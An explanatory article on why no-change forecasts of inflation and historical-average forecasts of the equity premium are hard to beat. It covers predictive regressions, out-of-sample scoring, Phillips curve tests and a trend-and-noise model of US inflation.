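# Why random-walk forecasts of inflation and historical-average forecasts of stock returns are hard to beat

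## Inflation, the equity premium and how forecasts of them are scored

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the return on short-term government bills over the same period. Economists have tried for decades to forecast both with models that draw on unemployment, interest rates, dividends and other data, but a very simple forecast of each has proved hard to beat. For inflation, the simple forecast is that prices will rise over the next year as fast as they rose over the last one. For the equity premium, it is that stocks will outperform bills by their past average margin. Economists use these two forecasts as benchmarks, and a model has to be more accurate than the benchmark to show that it adds something.

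### The two quantities and who needs forecasts of them

Inflation figures come from a price index, which tracks the cost of a broad set of goods and services. Stock and Watson, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, define inflation over four quarters as 100 × ln(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₄), where Pₜ is the index in quarter t. This formula gives nearly the ordinary percentage change, so a rise in the index from 100 to 103 counts as inflation of 2.96%. The United States has several price indexes, including the consumer price index and the broader deflator for gross domestic product. Results in this field depend to a surprising degree on which index and years a study uses.

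Central banks need inflation forecasts because a change in interest rates takes time to affect prices. Most forecasting studies therefore look one or two years ahead. After the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in September 2026 and held it there in late October, analysts searched the new price figures for hints about its December decision (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). Private parties also need forecasts when they make long-term commitments in money terms, such as wage agreements or fixed-rate loans, because the real value of these commitments depends on future inflation (Kabukçuoğlu and Martínez-García, 2015, *What Helps Forecast U.S. Inflation?*).

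The usual American measure of the equity premium is the return on the S&P 500 index, including dividends, minus the Treasury bill rate. Campbell (2008), in *Viewpoint*, notes that anyone who divides savings between stocks and safe assets needs some estimate of the premium. An investor who expects stocks to earn 2% a year more than bills has much less reason to bear the risk than one who expects 6%.

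### The two benchmarks

Write πₜ for inflation over the four quarters that end at date t, and put a hat on a forecast. The inflation benchmark is then

π̂ₜ₊₄ = πₜ

This is a random-walk, or no-change, forecast that inflation will stay where it is. A forecaster still has to decide whether to measure current inflation over the latest month, quarter or year. The version above, which uses inflation over the past four quarters as the forecast for the next four, is called the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, after the economists who made it famous in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* For example, EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) gives American consumer price inflation as 3.7% over the twelve months to September 2026, so the forecast for the twelve months to September 2027 is also 3.7%. Nobody could make the same forecast a month later,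 because the government shutdown of 2025 had interrupted data collection, and without an index for October 2025 there was no twelve-month rate for October 2026.

The stock-market benchmark is the historical average. With r₁ for the equity premium in the first period on record and rₜ for the latest,

r̄ₜ₊₁ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ) / t

Both formulas can be derived from a random walk. A series follows a random walk if each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step. If a constant is also added at every step, the random walk has drift. Suppose the logarithm of stock prices follows a random walk with constant drift. The return in any period is then the drift plus an unpredictable surprise, so the expected return is the same in every period and can be estimated by the average of past returns. Neely, Rapach and colleagues (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, accordingly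 treat the historical average as the forecast of a random walk with drift. (Strictly, the premium includes dividends and subtracts the bill rate, so the series that follows the random walk is the accumulated excess return, but the reasoning is the same.) Campbell traces the habit of forecasting with the average to the 1960s and 1970s, when economists took the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect available information, to mean that the true premium was constant. If so, more data would bring the estimate ever closer to the true premium.

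The random-walk forecast of inflation applies the random walk to the inflation rate, not the price level, so it predicts that prices will keep rising at last year's pace. American consumer prices rose 22.0% over the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026), which is about 4.1% a year. A no-change forecast of the price level would have predicted zero inflation throughout. A random walk with drift in the price level would have predicted inflation at some long-run average, the exact counterpart of the stock-market benchmark.

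The random-walk forecast of inflation puts all its weight on the latest year, while the historical-average forecast of stock returns weights every year on record equally. If inflation jumps from 2% to 8%, the random-walk forecast rises by six percentage points. If stocks beat bills by 15 points in one year, after a century in which the average was 5, the historical average rises by about a tenth of a point.

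Neither forecast uses a predictor, meaning a variable known on the forecast date that might carry information about the future. The FRBSF Economic Letter (2002) points out that the no-change forecast of inflation assumes the current unemployment rate provides no useful information about future inflation. The historical average likewise leaves out dividends, earnings and interest rates. Forecasters have to estimate only one number for the historical average and none for the random walk.

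### Predictive regressions

Most of the models that compete with these benchmarks are predictive regressions. For stocks, the standard form relates the premium in each period to the value of a predictor one period earlier:

rₜ₊₁ = α + β xₜ + εₜ₊₁

The predictor x might be the dividend-price ratio, which is the past year's dividends divided by the current share price. The term ε stands for everything the predictor does not account for. The forecaster estimates α and β, usually by least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of squared errors over past periods. If the estimates of α and β are −2 and 2 and the dividend-price ratio is 3%, the forecast premium is −2 + 2 × 3 = 4%.

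*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares the common inflation models, which work in the same way. An autoregression forecasts inflation as α + β πₜ, where πₜ is current inflation and α and β are estimated. A Phillips curve forecast adds a measure of economic activity, in this case the gap between unemployment and its average over the preceding sixty months. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster can regress inflation four quarters ahead directly on today's variables, or estimate a one-quarter-ahead model and feed its forecasts back into it until they cover the year.

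Each benchmark is a special case of the larger model. Set β to zero in the stock-return regression and only the constant is left, and its least-squares estimate is the mean of past premiums, in other words the historical average. For inflation, subtract current inflation from both sides of the Phillips curve equation, so that the regression explains the change in inflation. With every coefficient at zero the forecast change is zero, and that is the random-walk forecast. Statisticians call two models nested when the simpler one is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. (Nesting also upsets the usual significance tests.)

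In-sample fit therefore makes the larger model look better than it is. A fit is in-sample when it is measured on the same data used to estimate the regression's coefficients. Least squares can set β to zero, so on those data the larger model's squared error cannot exceed that of the constant alone. This means the in-sample R², the share of the variation in the premium that the regression explains, cannot be negative before any adjustment for the number of coefficients. Even a predictor made of random numbers will show some fit.

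An out-of-sample forecast uses only data from before the period in question, so the larger model can do worse than the smaller one. Neely, Rapach and colleagues (2010), in *Forecasting the Equity Risk Premium*, point out that in-sample tests have more power to detect a real relation because they use all the data, whereas out-of-sample tests guard against overfitting and show whether the relation is stable. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, accept that a researcher with complete confidence in the form of the model should rely on in-sample tests. Few researchers have that confidence, and Welch and Goyal use out-of-sample performance to check whether the model has the right form. They want a model to succeed on both tests, and one with no in-sample fit does not interest them, however good its forecasts turn out to be.

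### Replaying the past

Researchers can't practically wait thirty years for thirty annual forecasts, so they replay the past. For a regression with data from 1927, a researcher might estimate α and β from the figures up to 1964, forecast the premium for 1965, and record the error. The researcher then adds the 1965 data, estimates the coefficients again, forecasts 1966, and repeats this to the end of the record. Researchers call the results "pseudo out-of-sample" forecasts, or more plainly, replayed forecasts. Stock and Watson stress that researchers should use no information from after the forecast date, either to estimate the model or to choose it.

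At each step the researcher has to decide how much past data to use. An expanding window starts at a fixed date and grows by one observation at a time. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest observation whenever a new one is added. Stock and Watson use both, with expanding windows that start in 1953 where the data allow and rolling windows of ten years. A rolling window makes sense if the relation between predictor and outcome changes over time, because old data can then bias the estimates. But discarding data also makes the estimated coefficients noisier, and Neely and colleagues cite work showing that the best window may well include data from before a known break.

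A model and its benchmark can be estimated over different periods. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) compares regressions on rolling twenty-year windows with a historical average over an expanding window. In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008), Campbell and Thompson compute the average from stock returns going back to 1871, although many predictors have much shorter records, which favors the average. They argue that this advantage exists in the real world, where an investor with twenty years of data on a new predictor also has more than a century of returns to average. This defense seems fair if the aim is to find the better forecast, but less convincing if the aim is to learn whether the predictor carries any information.

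A replay can still use information that forecasters did not have at the time. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a strict replay needs real-time data, the numbers as first published. Figures also come out with a delay, so Welch and Goyal wait an extra month before using each inflation figure in their monthly regressions. Later data can also enter a predictor in ways that are harder to spot. One well-known predictor measures consumption relative to wealth and income, using weights from a regression over the whole sample, including years after the forecast date. Welch and Goyal rebuilt it with weights that an investor could have computed on each date. Researchers cannot remove their own hindsight in this way, because anyone who picks a predictor today knows roughly how the last fifty years went.

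### Scoring

The replay produces two lists of errors, one for the model and one for the benchmark, over the same dates. The usual summary is the mean squared error (MSE): square each error, then take the average. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the forecast, so that an RMSE of 2 for inflation means misses of around two percentage points. Two ratios then compare the model with the benchmark:

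relative RMSE = RMSE of the model / RMSE of the benchmark

out-of-sample R² = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of the benchmark

Inflation studies tend to report relative RMSE, while stock-return studies tend to report out-of-sample R². A model is more accurate than the benchmark when its relative RMSE is below one or, equivalently, when its out-of-sample R² is above zero. Suppose the benchmark has an MSE of 4.00 and the model an MSE of 4.20. The ratio of the two is 1.05, so out-of-sample R² is −5%. The RMSEs are 2.00 and about 2.05, so relative RMSE is about 1.025. By either measure, the model is slightly less accurate than the benchmark.

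Out-of-sample R² differs from in-sample R² in its denominator. The in-sample version compares a regression with the mean of the whole period, which nobody knew until the period was over, while the out-of-sample version compares it with the average as it stood on each forecast date. Papers also differ in the version they report. Welch and Goyal mostly adjust for the number of coefficients, while Campbell and Thompson use the plain formula above.

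Because errors are squared, one miss of four points adds as much to the total as four misses of two points, and a couple of extreme years can decide a comparison that covers decades. A single average also doesn't show when a model did well, so Stock and Watson also compute the RMSE over a moving window of fifteen quarters. Welch and Goyal plot a running total of the benchmark's squared errors minus the model's, which rises in years when the model was closer and falls in years when the historical average was closer.

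Stock returns are very noisy. From 1872 to 2005, by Welch and Goyal's figures, the equity premium averaged 4.85% a year with a standard deviation of 17.79%. If the years are independent draws, the standard error of that average is about 1.5 points, so with 134 years of data the true premium could still be anywhere between roughly 2% and 8%. Even a good predictor would reduce forecast errors only slightly. A forecaster who had known the 4.85% average in advance would still have had an RMSE of 17.79 points, and a predictor with an out-of-sample R² of 2% would lower that to about 17.6. Monthly returns are noisier relative to the premium, and Neely and colleagues regard a monthly R² near 0.5% as enough to matter to an investor.

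One would expect a useful predictor to produce small gains of this kind, so it is puzzling that many predictors with a good in-sample record show no gain out-of-sample. Atkeson and Ohanian found this when unemployment was used to forecast inflation, and Welch and Goyal found it for most of the variables that finance researchers had proposed for predicting stock returns. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), the dividend-price ratio was the only standard stock-market predictor tested that had a lower squared error than the historical average.

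## Inflation models tested against the random walk on past data

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published British data for 1861 to 1957 showing that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Employers who cannot find workers bid up wages, and higher wages can raise prices. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001) recounts how American policymakers soon used this relation, the Phillips curve, to predict inflation from current unemployment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that once people expect higher inflation, they build it into their wage demands, so inflation cannot stay steady for long while unemployment is low. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, and the original curve stopped being useful for forecasting.

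### The Phillips curve forecast and its good years

Economists kept the link to unemployment but applied it to the change in inflation instead of the level. In the textbook version,

πₜ₊₄ − πₜ = α + β uₜ + εₜ₊₄

where uₜ is the unemployment rate and β is negative. The forecast change is zero when unemployment equals −α/β, a rate that economists call the NAIRU, for non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment. Write u* for the NAIRU, and the forecast becomes

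π̂ₜ₊₄ = πₜ + β (uₜ − u*)

The Phillips curve forecast is the Atkeson-Ohanian random-walk forecast plus a correction for slack, meaning unused capacity in the economy. Clement reports that in American data for 1960 to 1983, the NAIRU was about 6%, and unemployment of 5% pointed to a rise in inflation of 0.6 percentage points over the next year. If inflation were 4%, the Phillips curve forecast would be 4.6% and the random-walk forecast 4%. The comparisons in this section test whether the correction makes the forecast more accurate.

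Forecasters rarely used the bare Phillips curve. Robert Gordon's "triangle" model forecasts inflation from unemployment, 24 quarters of past inflation, and supply shocks such as jumps in food, energy and import prices. Other versions replace unemployment with the output gap, the difference between actual output and an estimate of what the economy can sustainably produce.

Phillips curve forecasts became well regarded in the early 1980s, when unemployment jumped and inflation then fell, much as the models implied. When Stock and Watson tested the triangle model and a simpler one on past data, both had smaller errors than an autoregression for almost all of 1965 to 1990. The main exception was around 1986, when oil prices dropped temporarily. Stockton and Glassman had reported a similar result in 1987. In their two-year-ahead forecasts for 1977 to 1984, a triangle model had a relative RMSE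 of 0.80 against an autoregression, while models based on the money supply did worse than the autoregression.

In *Forecasting Inflation*, Stock and Watson (1999) simulated forecasts of inflation twelve months ahead, using 168 economic indicators one at a time. When they used unemployment as the predictor, the root mean squared error was 11% lower than an autoregression's in 1970–1983 but 1% higher in 1984–1996. They still considered the Phillips curve useful, because an index combining dozens of measures of economic activity beat the autoregression in both periods. They also found that the relation had shifted over time, and that the shift was easier to detect in the coefficients on past inflation than in those on activity.

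In-sample fit did not predict the decline. Stephen Cecchetti tested eighteen predictors in 1995 and found that how well a predictor fit past data was essentially unrelated to how well it forecast afterwards.

### Atkeson and Ohanian's contest

All these studies used an autoregression as the benchmark. In 2001 Atkeson and Ohanian replaced it with a random-walk forecast, now called the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, and the Phillips curve's remaining advantage disappeared.

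They simulated forecasts four quarters ahead for 1984 to 1999 with three kinds of model: the textbook equation above, a version with several past values of unemployment and inflation, and a version that replaced unemployment with an index of 85 activity indicators. They applied the two richer versions to the consumer price index, to the same index without food and energy (the "core" index), and to the deflator for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), a broader measure of consumer prices. Varying the number of past values gave 264 specifications. The best of these Phillips curve forecasts had an RMSE 1% below that of the random walk, which repeats last year's inflation, and the worst had an RMSE 94% above it. By Clement's account, the textbook equation's RMSE was 88% above the random walk's.

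Atkeson and Ohanian also tested whether the models could predict if inflation was about to rise or fall. The models' predictions were right no more often than a coin flip. Forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff did no better than the random walk either. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that the search for another forecasting model of this kind "should be abandoned", though Kevin Lansing of the San Francisco Fed points out that they did not offer the random walk as a theory of how inflation works.

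Changes in the slope β explain much of this. Unemployment of 4% implied a rise in inflation of about one point over the following year in the data for 1960 to 1983, but only about a quarter of a point in the data for 1984 to 1999. A forecaster in the 1990s who estimated the slope on all past data would have combined the two periods and predicted too large a change in inflation. Lansing estimated the slope over successive fifteen-year windows and got values from −1.17 to +0.05. A positive slope would imply that low unemployment predicts falling inflation. The NAIRU also changed. In the late 1990s unemployment fell to its lowest rate in thirty years, and standard models kept forecasting a rise in inflation that did not come. Stock and Watson attribute this partly to strong productivity growth, which held down prices and which the statistics of the time did not capture.

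### How much depends on the period

Other economists checked the result within a year or two, and it held for the years after 1984. Christopher Sims confirmed it but stressed that the random walk had done poorly over 1979–1983. Jonas Fisher, Chin Te Liu and Ruilin Zhou estimated their models on fifteen-year windows and found that Phillips curve forecasts were more accurate than the random walk from 1977 to 1984 but less accurate from 1985 to 2000. Even in the later years, the more accurate forecast could depend on the price index. Over 1993–2000, the random walk was better for the core consumer price index, while the Phillips curve was better for PCE inflation.

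Stock and Watson later made the same comparison using forty years of data on the full consumer price index. The table gives the RMSE, in percentage points, of forecasts four quarters ahead. The figures are calculated from Stock and Watson's published ratios, so the last digit is approximate.

| Period | Atkeson-Ohanian forecast | Autoregression | Phillips curve forecast with unemployment | Phillips curve RMSE / Atkeson-Ohanian RMSE |
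|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1976 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 1.91 | 0.78 |
| 1977–1984 | 2.63 | 2.47 | 2.16 | 0.82 |
| 1985–1992 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 0.98 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.19 |

Before 1985 the unemployment model beat the random walk by about a fifth, but after 1993 it lost by nearly as much. The random walk's errors shrank between those periods, from around 2.5 points to between 0.75 and 1.4. Inflation moved less, which left less for any model to predict (this argument can be made precise with the trend-and-noise model, a fitted model of inflation). The autoregression, another simple forecast, had slightly smaller errors than the random walk in 1993–2000.

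The forecast horizon matters too. Atkeson and Ohanian tested only four-quarter forecasts. Fisher, Liu and Zhou also tested two-year forecasts, and the Phillips curve consistently beat the random walk at that horizon. This makes some sense if slack affects prices slowly.

Fisher, Liu and Zhou found that Phillips curve forecasts with the activity index got the direction of change in inflation right 60 to 70% of the time. This would be an advantage for a central bank that mainly wants to know whether inflation will rise or fall, because the random walk predicts no change. But the samples are small enough that chance could explain the result. Over sixteen independent years, a fair coin has a 23% chance of being right at least ten times, which is 63% of the time.

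### Output gaps in real time

The tests so far mostly used unemployment and activity data as they stood years later. This is a minor flaw for unemployment but a serious one for the output gap, the difference between what the economy produced and what it could have produced, because nobody can observe the second amount. Statisticians usually estimate it by drawing a smooth trend through past output. For the most recent data, they have to guess whether a movement in output is a change in the trend or a temporary departure from it, and they can only tell which it was once later data arrive.

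Orphanides and van Norden (2003), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, used twelve methods to estimate the output gap for each quarter from 1965 to 1999 with only the data available at the time. They then compared these estimates with the gap as it looked in early 2000. The revisions were often as large as the gap itself. With one popular smoothing method, a forecaster in early 1969 would have seen output below its trend over the previous two years and expected inflation to ease. In the final data, output over the previous year was above trend. In early 1996 the error was in the opposite direction, as output seemed to be above trend but was below it in the final data.

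Orphanides and van Norden then used the gaps to forecast inflation, with the equation

πₜ₊₄ = α + Σ βᵢ πₜ₋ᵢ + Σ γᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ₊₄

where πₜ₊₄ on the left is inflation over the next four quarters, πₜ₋ᵢ on the right is inflation in single past quarters, and yₜ₋ᵢ is the output gap in the same quarters. When they fitted the equation to final data, many of the gaps seemed to be useful predictors. When they replayed the forecasts with real-time gaps, the forecasts were often less accurate than ones that left the gap out. They called the gap's apparent predictive ability "mostly illusory". Consumer prices undergo almost no revision, so the trouble lay with the gap and the coefficients estimated from it.

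The test's main benchmark was not a random walk, and its result varies by period. Stock and Watson report that, in a later version of the study, forecasts using real-time gaps beat an autoregression before 1983 but not from 1984 to 2002. Still, the test weakens the case for any Phillips curve whose good record depends on revised data.

### Success in episodes

By 2008, studies of inflation forecasting were hard to compare because nearly every one used its own period, price index and benchmark. Stock and Watson therefore compared 192 forecasting procedures on the same American data, which ran from 1953 to early 2008 and included five measures of inflation. Of the procedures, 157 were separate models and 35 were ways of combining forecasts. The benchmark was the trend-and-noise model, which represents inflation as a slowly moving trend plus short-lived noise and, like the random walk, does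 not use unemployment.

After 1985, almost no forecast beat that benchmark on average. Averaging many Phillips curve forecasts had helped in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the combined forecast had a relative RMSE of 0.86, but in the later periods the individual forecasts were all poor, and so was their average. Stock and Watson also explained why some papers had claimed large gains for these years. One study reported a relative RMSE of 0.80 for 1983–2003, but its sample included 1983, and it compared forecasts with an autoregression, whose large errors in that period lowered the ratio.

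The averages don't show how the accuracy of Phillips curve forecasts changed over time. The forecasts did well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. Most measures of economic activity gave useful forecasts in the good periods, but hardly any did in the bad ones. Whether a forecaster used an activity measure at all therefore mattered more than which one they chose.

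Stock and Watson found that Phillips curve forecasts were substantially better than the benchmark when unemployment was more than 1.5 points above or below their estimate of the NAIRU, and worse when it was close to the NAIRU. This may be because, in the forecast formula, the right correction is close to zero when uₜ is close to u*, so whatever correction the model makes comes mostly from errors in its estimated coefficients. If the gap is three points, even a rough estimate of β moves the forecast in the right direction. Fisher, Liu and Zhou had proposed instead that Phillips curves do better when inflation is volatile, but Stock and Watson found only limited support for this.

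A forecaster could not have used the 1.5-point rule at the time. Stock and Watson estimated the NAIRU from data before and after each date, so the gap for 1990 depended partly on unemployment in later years. Orphanides and van Norden's work on output shows how wrong estimates made without later data can be. Stock and Watson acknowledged this problem. Much of the formal evidence implies that a forecaster who learns that unemployment will jump by two points next quarter should leave the inflation forecast unchanged, but they suspected that most working forecasters would lower it and thought this might be justified.

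### The surge of 2021–2023

The random walk did poorly after the pandemic, when a surge in prices produced the first large movement in inflation since the early 1980s. Neri, Conflitti and Lin (2026), in *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*, report that euro-area inflation peaked at 10.6% in October 2022. The random-walk forecast for the following year was therefore also 10.6%. Inflation then averaged about 2.4% until the middle of 2025, so the forecast was roughly eight points too high.

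Unemployment would not have helped much in forecasting the rise in euro-area inflation. Neri and colleagues find that inflation climbed while unemployment stayed close to its estimated trend. When uₜ − u* is zero, the textbook Phillips curve forecast is the same as the random walk, whatever the slope. Neri and colleagues estimate a much steeper slope for 2022–2025 than for the years before, and they connect it to firms' pricing. Firms changed about 12% of prices each month at the height of the surge, against 8% before it. But the steeper slope is an in-sample estimate, and a forecaster in 2021 had only the flat slope of the previous decade to use. Storm's *The art of paradigm maintenance* reports a similar criticism for the United States, that unemployment and output gaps failed to signal an overheating economy.

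Many economists concluded that unemployment was the wrong measure of slack. Benigno and Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, instead use the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker and propose a non-linear Phillips curve, on which inflation reacts much more strongly once the labor market is tight. *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve* (2025) estimates a slope in American data of about −0.75 in ordinary times and −1.0 when vacancies outnumber the unemployed. The difference is modest, and the tight periods are few and full of supply shocks. Both papers fit curves to past inflation. Earlier non-linear Phillips curves had also fitted well in-sample, but when Stock and Watson surveyed that literature in 2008, they found no benefit in forecasts replayed on past data.

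Barnichon and Shapiro (2024), in *Phillips Meets Beveridge*, tested one-year-ahead forecasts on past data. They estimated models on rolling ten-year windows, each with a different measure of slack, and compared the squared errors. Over 1977–2023, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment did about 30% better than the unemployment rate. Most of the recent difference came from the post-pandemic inflation surge. The measures performed almost identically from 2005 to 2019, and after the pandemic all of them forecast much worse than before, although the vacancy ratio worsened less. This is good evidence that vacancies carry information that unemployment misses. But the benchmark was the unemployment model, so the results don't show whether the vacancy ratio would beat a random walk, which forecasts that inflation will equal last year's rate.

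*Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sedai Sharma, 2026) tests 3,968 combinations of predictors, drawn from measures of activity, inflation expectations, oil prices and financial conditions, on forecasts of past American core PCE inflation, using data up to early 2025. It compares each combination with seven benchmarks that use only past inflation, such as autregressions and an average of past changes. The traditional Phillips curves beat all seven benchmarks in 2% of cases at six quarters ahead, 0% at seven and 4% at eight.

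A second version of the same models did better. Bargman and colleagues assumed that all the predictors in a combination reflect a single hidden pressure on prices, so that each affects inflation with the same pattern of delays. For three predictors and eight quarters, this cuts the number of coefficients from 25 to 12. These models beat all seven benchmarks in 12%, 27% and 45% of cases at the same horizons. The gains were small, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the test easily misses small, steady gains because it treats the errors of the model and the benchmark as unrelated. A bigger concern for the Phillips curve is that the most accurate models did reasonably well in 2021–2023 but unevenly in other years, so their rank may depend heavily on a single episode.

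Bargman and colleagues forecast changes in inflation from one quarter to the next and did not include the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast among their benchmarks. So there is still no clean test on past U.S. data that compares labor-market tightness or a non-linear curve with the four-quarter random walk through the inflation surge. The closest evidence goes against traditional Phillips curves and mildly favors versions with fewer coefficients at horizons near two years.

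Models that relied on labor-market tightness also forecast poorly as inflation came down. Employ America's *Misled by the Phillips Curve*, a critique by an American policy group, compares the forecasts that Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prachi Mishra published in 2022 with inflation in the months that followed. Almost all of the forecasts were too high. A Phillips curve steep enough to explain the rise in inflation can easily fail to predict the decline, though a few months of one episode are too little evidence to reject a model.

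### Evidence from outside the United States

*Evaluating Phillips Curve Based Inflation Forecasts in Europe* (Croonenbroeck and Stadtmann, 2012) repeated Atkeson and Ohanian's comparison of Phillips curve and random-walk forecasts for fifteen euro-area countries. The random walk gave better forecasts in almost all cases, even though the Phillips curves fitted the data rather well in-sample. This matches the American pattern, in countries with different labor markets. However, the fifteen countries share a central bank and many of the same shocks, so they are not fifteen independent tests.

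Banbura and Bobeica (2023), in *Does the Phillips curve help to forecast euro area inflation?*, conclude that it does, with qualifications. The working-paper version tests forecasts over 1994 to 2018, with real-time data from 2005. Most simple Phillips curves did well in some years and badly in others, but certain specifications usually beat a benchmark that used only past inflation. Forecasting was hardest in the years before the launch of the euro and after the debt crisis, when the trend in inflation was difficult to identify. Béreau, Faubert and Schmidt (2018), in *Explaining and Forecasting Euro Area Inflation*, also find that the curve's forecasting ability is unstable. They find oil and import prices more useful than measures of slack in the world economy.

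*Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025) reports that machine-learning versions of the Phillips curve forecast Indian inflation better than a random walk four quarters ahead, though their advantage varied more after the pandemic. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a paper on the Bank of England, Coroneo (2025) reviews the wider literature and finds that often no single method consistently outperforms naive forecasts over long periods. Coroneo attributes this to simple forecasts being robust and less prone to overfitting.

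### Few years and much hindsight

Quarterly forecasts for 1984 to 1999 provide only about sixteen non-overlapping results, because each of the roughly sixty forecasts covers four quarters and shares three of them with the next. Stock and Watson make the same point about 1990–2003, which has only fourteen non-overlapping forecast errors. With fourteen errors each, two equally accurate models whose errors are normal and unrelated would still have a relative RMSE below 0.58 or above 1.73 about one time in twenty. In practice rival models tend to miss in the same years, which narrows the range a good deal, but a ratio of 0.95 or 1.05 over such a period is still weak evidence that either model is better. In a simulation study, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken concluded that much of the poor record of real-time output gaps could have arisen by chance even if the Phillips curve had been stable.

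Large swings in unemployment or inflation are rarer still, and the American record since 1960 contains perhaps three or four of them.

Some forecasts also have good records because they were chosen with hindsight. Marie Diron and Benoît Mojon found that a constant forecast of 2% would have beaten the random walk two years ahead for American core PCE inflation from 1995 to 2007. Nobody in 1995 had a firm reason to pick 2%, because the Federal Reserve had no published target. Less obvious cases are common. Barnichon and Shapiro's main unemployment series leaves out temporary layoffs to remove the 2020 spike, a sensible choice that no forecaster would have thought to make in 2019. The vacancy ratio became popular after it had fitted the surge. When a study tries 3,968 combinations, some will do well by luck, so the best one's record is a poor guide to how it will do next.

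The random-walk benchmark has the same weakness, since Stock and Watson found that its four-quarter version outperformed other simple forecasts only at the four-quarter horizon and only from 1984 to 1999.

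## A fitted model of inflation that explains when the random walk wins

The Atkeson-Ohanian forecast's good record after 1984 could be luck or the result of a change in how inflation moves. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, argue for the second explanation. They fit a very small model to U.S. inflation and find that one number in it changed greatly around 1984. The Atkeson-Ohanian forecast is poor under the old value but close to the best possible forecast from past inflation alone under the new one.

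### Forecast errors before and after 1984

Stock and Watson begin with replayed forecasts of the GDP deflator, which show that inflation became easier to forecast after 1983 but that a simple method became harder to beat. Four quarters ahead, an autoregression's RMSE fell from 1.89 percentage points in 1970–1983 to 0.62 in 1984–2004. The forecast that added unemployment also improved, with its RMSE falling from about 1.77 points to 0.75, but its MSE went from 12% below the autoregression's in the first period (a ratio of 0.88) to 48% above it in the second (1.48).

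The same thing happened with every measure of economic activity that they could test in both periods. A shifting NAIRU, often suspected as the cause, doesn't explain it. When they let the NAIRU drift slowly over time, the ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.84, a worse result than with a fixed NAIRU. They therefore set unemployment aside and looked at how inflation behaves on its own.

### The trend-and-noise model

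Let πₜ now stand for inflation in a single quarter, at an annual rate. The model has two equations:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The trend τ is a random walk, so a trend shock ε shifts inflation permanently, while the noise η affects only one quarter. Both are unpredictable and unrelated to each other, and a forecaster sees only their combined effect on inflation. Since future shocks and noise are zero on average, the best forecast for any later quarter is today's estimate of the trend.

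To see how a forecaster should estimate the trend, take the change in inflation from one quarter to the next:

πₜ − πₜ₋₁ = εₜ + ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁

Consecutive changes in inflation share one noise term with opposite signs, so a rise tends to be followed by a partial fall. American data show this pattern, with a correlation between one quarter's change and the next of −0.19 in 1960–1983 and −0.42 in 1984–2004.

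The model has an equivalent form with a single shock:

πₜ − πₜ₋₁ = aₜ − θ aₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is the surprise in quarter t, the error of the best forecast made one quarter earlier. The moving-average coefficient θ is the fraction of each surprise that disappears in the next quarter. The rest, 1 − θ, stays in inflation permanently.

The two forms must imply the same variance for the change in inflation and the same covariance between consecutive changes. Write σε² for the variance of the trend shocks, ση² for that of the noise and σₐ² for that of the surprises. Then

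σε² + 2ση² = (1 + θ²) σₐ²

ση² = θ σₐ²

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives

(1 − θ)² / θ = σε² / ση²

so θ depends only on how large the trend shocks are relative to the noise. (The equation has two solutions, each the inverse of the other, and forecasters use the one below 1.)

For 1960–1983, Stock and Watson estimate a standard deviation of 0.914 points for the trend shocks and 0.662 for the noise. The ratio of trend variance to noise variance is 1.91, which gives θ = 0.275. For 1984–2004, the standard deviations are 0.259 and 0.610, the ratio is 0.18, and θ = 0.656. The standard deviation of the noise barely changed between the periods, and the difference is not statistically significant. The standard deviation of the trend shocks fell by more than two thirds, a change that is significant at the 0.1% level.

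The extreme cases of this model correspond to the two benchmarks. If there is no noise, θ is zero and the best forecast is the latest quarter's inflation. If there are no trend shocks, θ is 1 and the trend is constant, so the best estimate of the trend is the average of all past inflation, just as the historical-average forecast of the equity premium is the average of all past premiums.

### Weights on past quarters

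Between these extremes, the forecaster updates the trend estimate each quarter by moving part of the way towards the latest figure:

new estimate = (1 − θ) × latest inflation + θ × old estimate

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the latest quarter a weight of 1 − θ, the one before it (1 − θ)θ, the one before that (1 − θ)θ², and so on. The table compares these weights with those of the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, with θ rounded to 0.65 for the years after 1984 and 0.25 for the years before.

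| Quarter | Atkeson-Ohanian forecast | θ = 0.65 | θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| One earlier | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Two earlier | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Three earlier | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| All older quarters | 0 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

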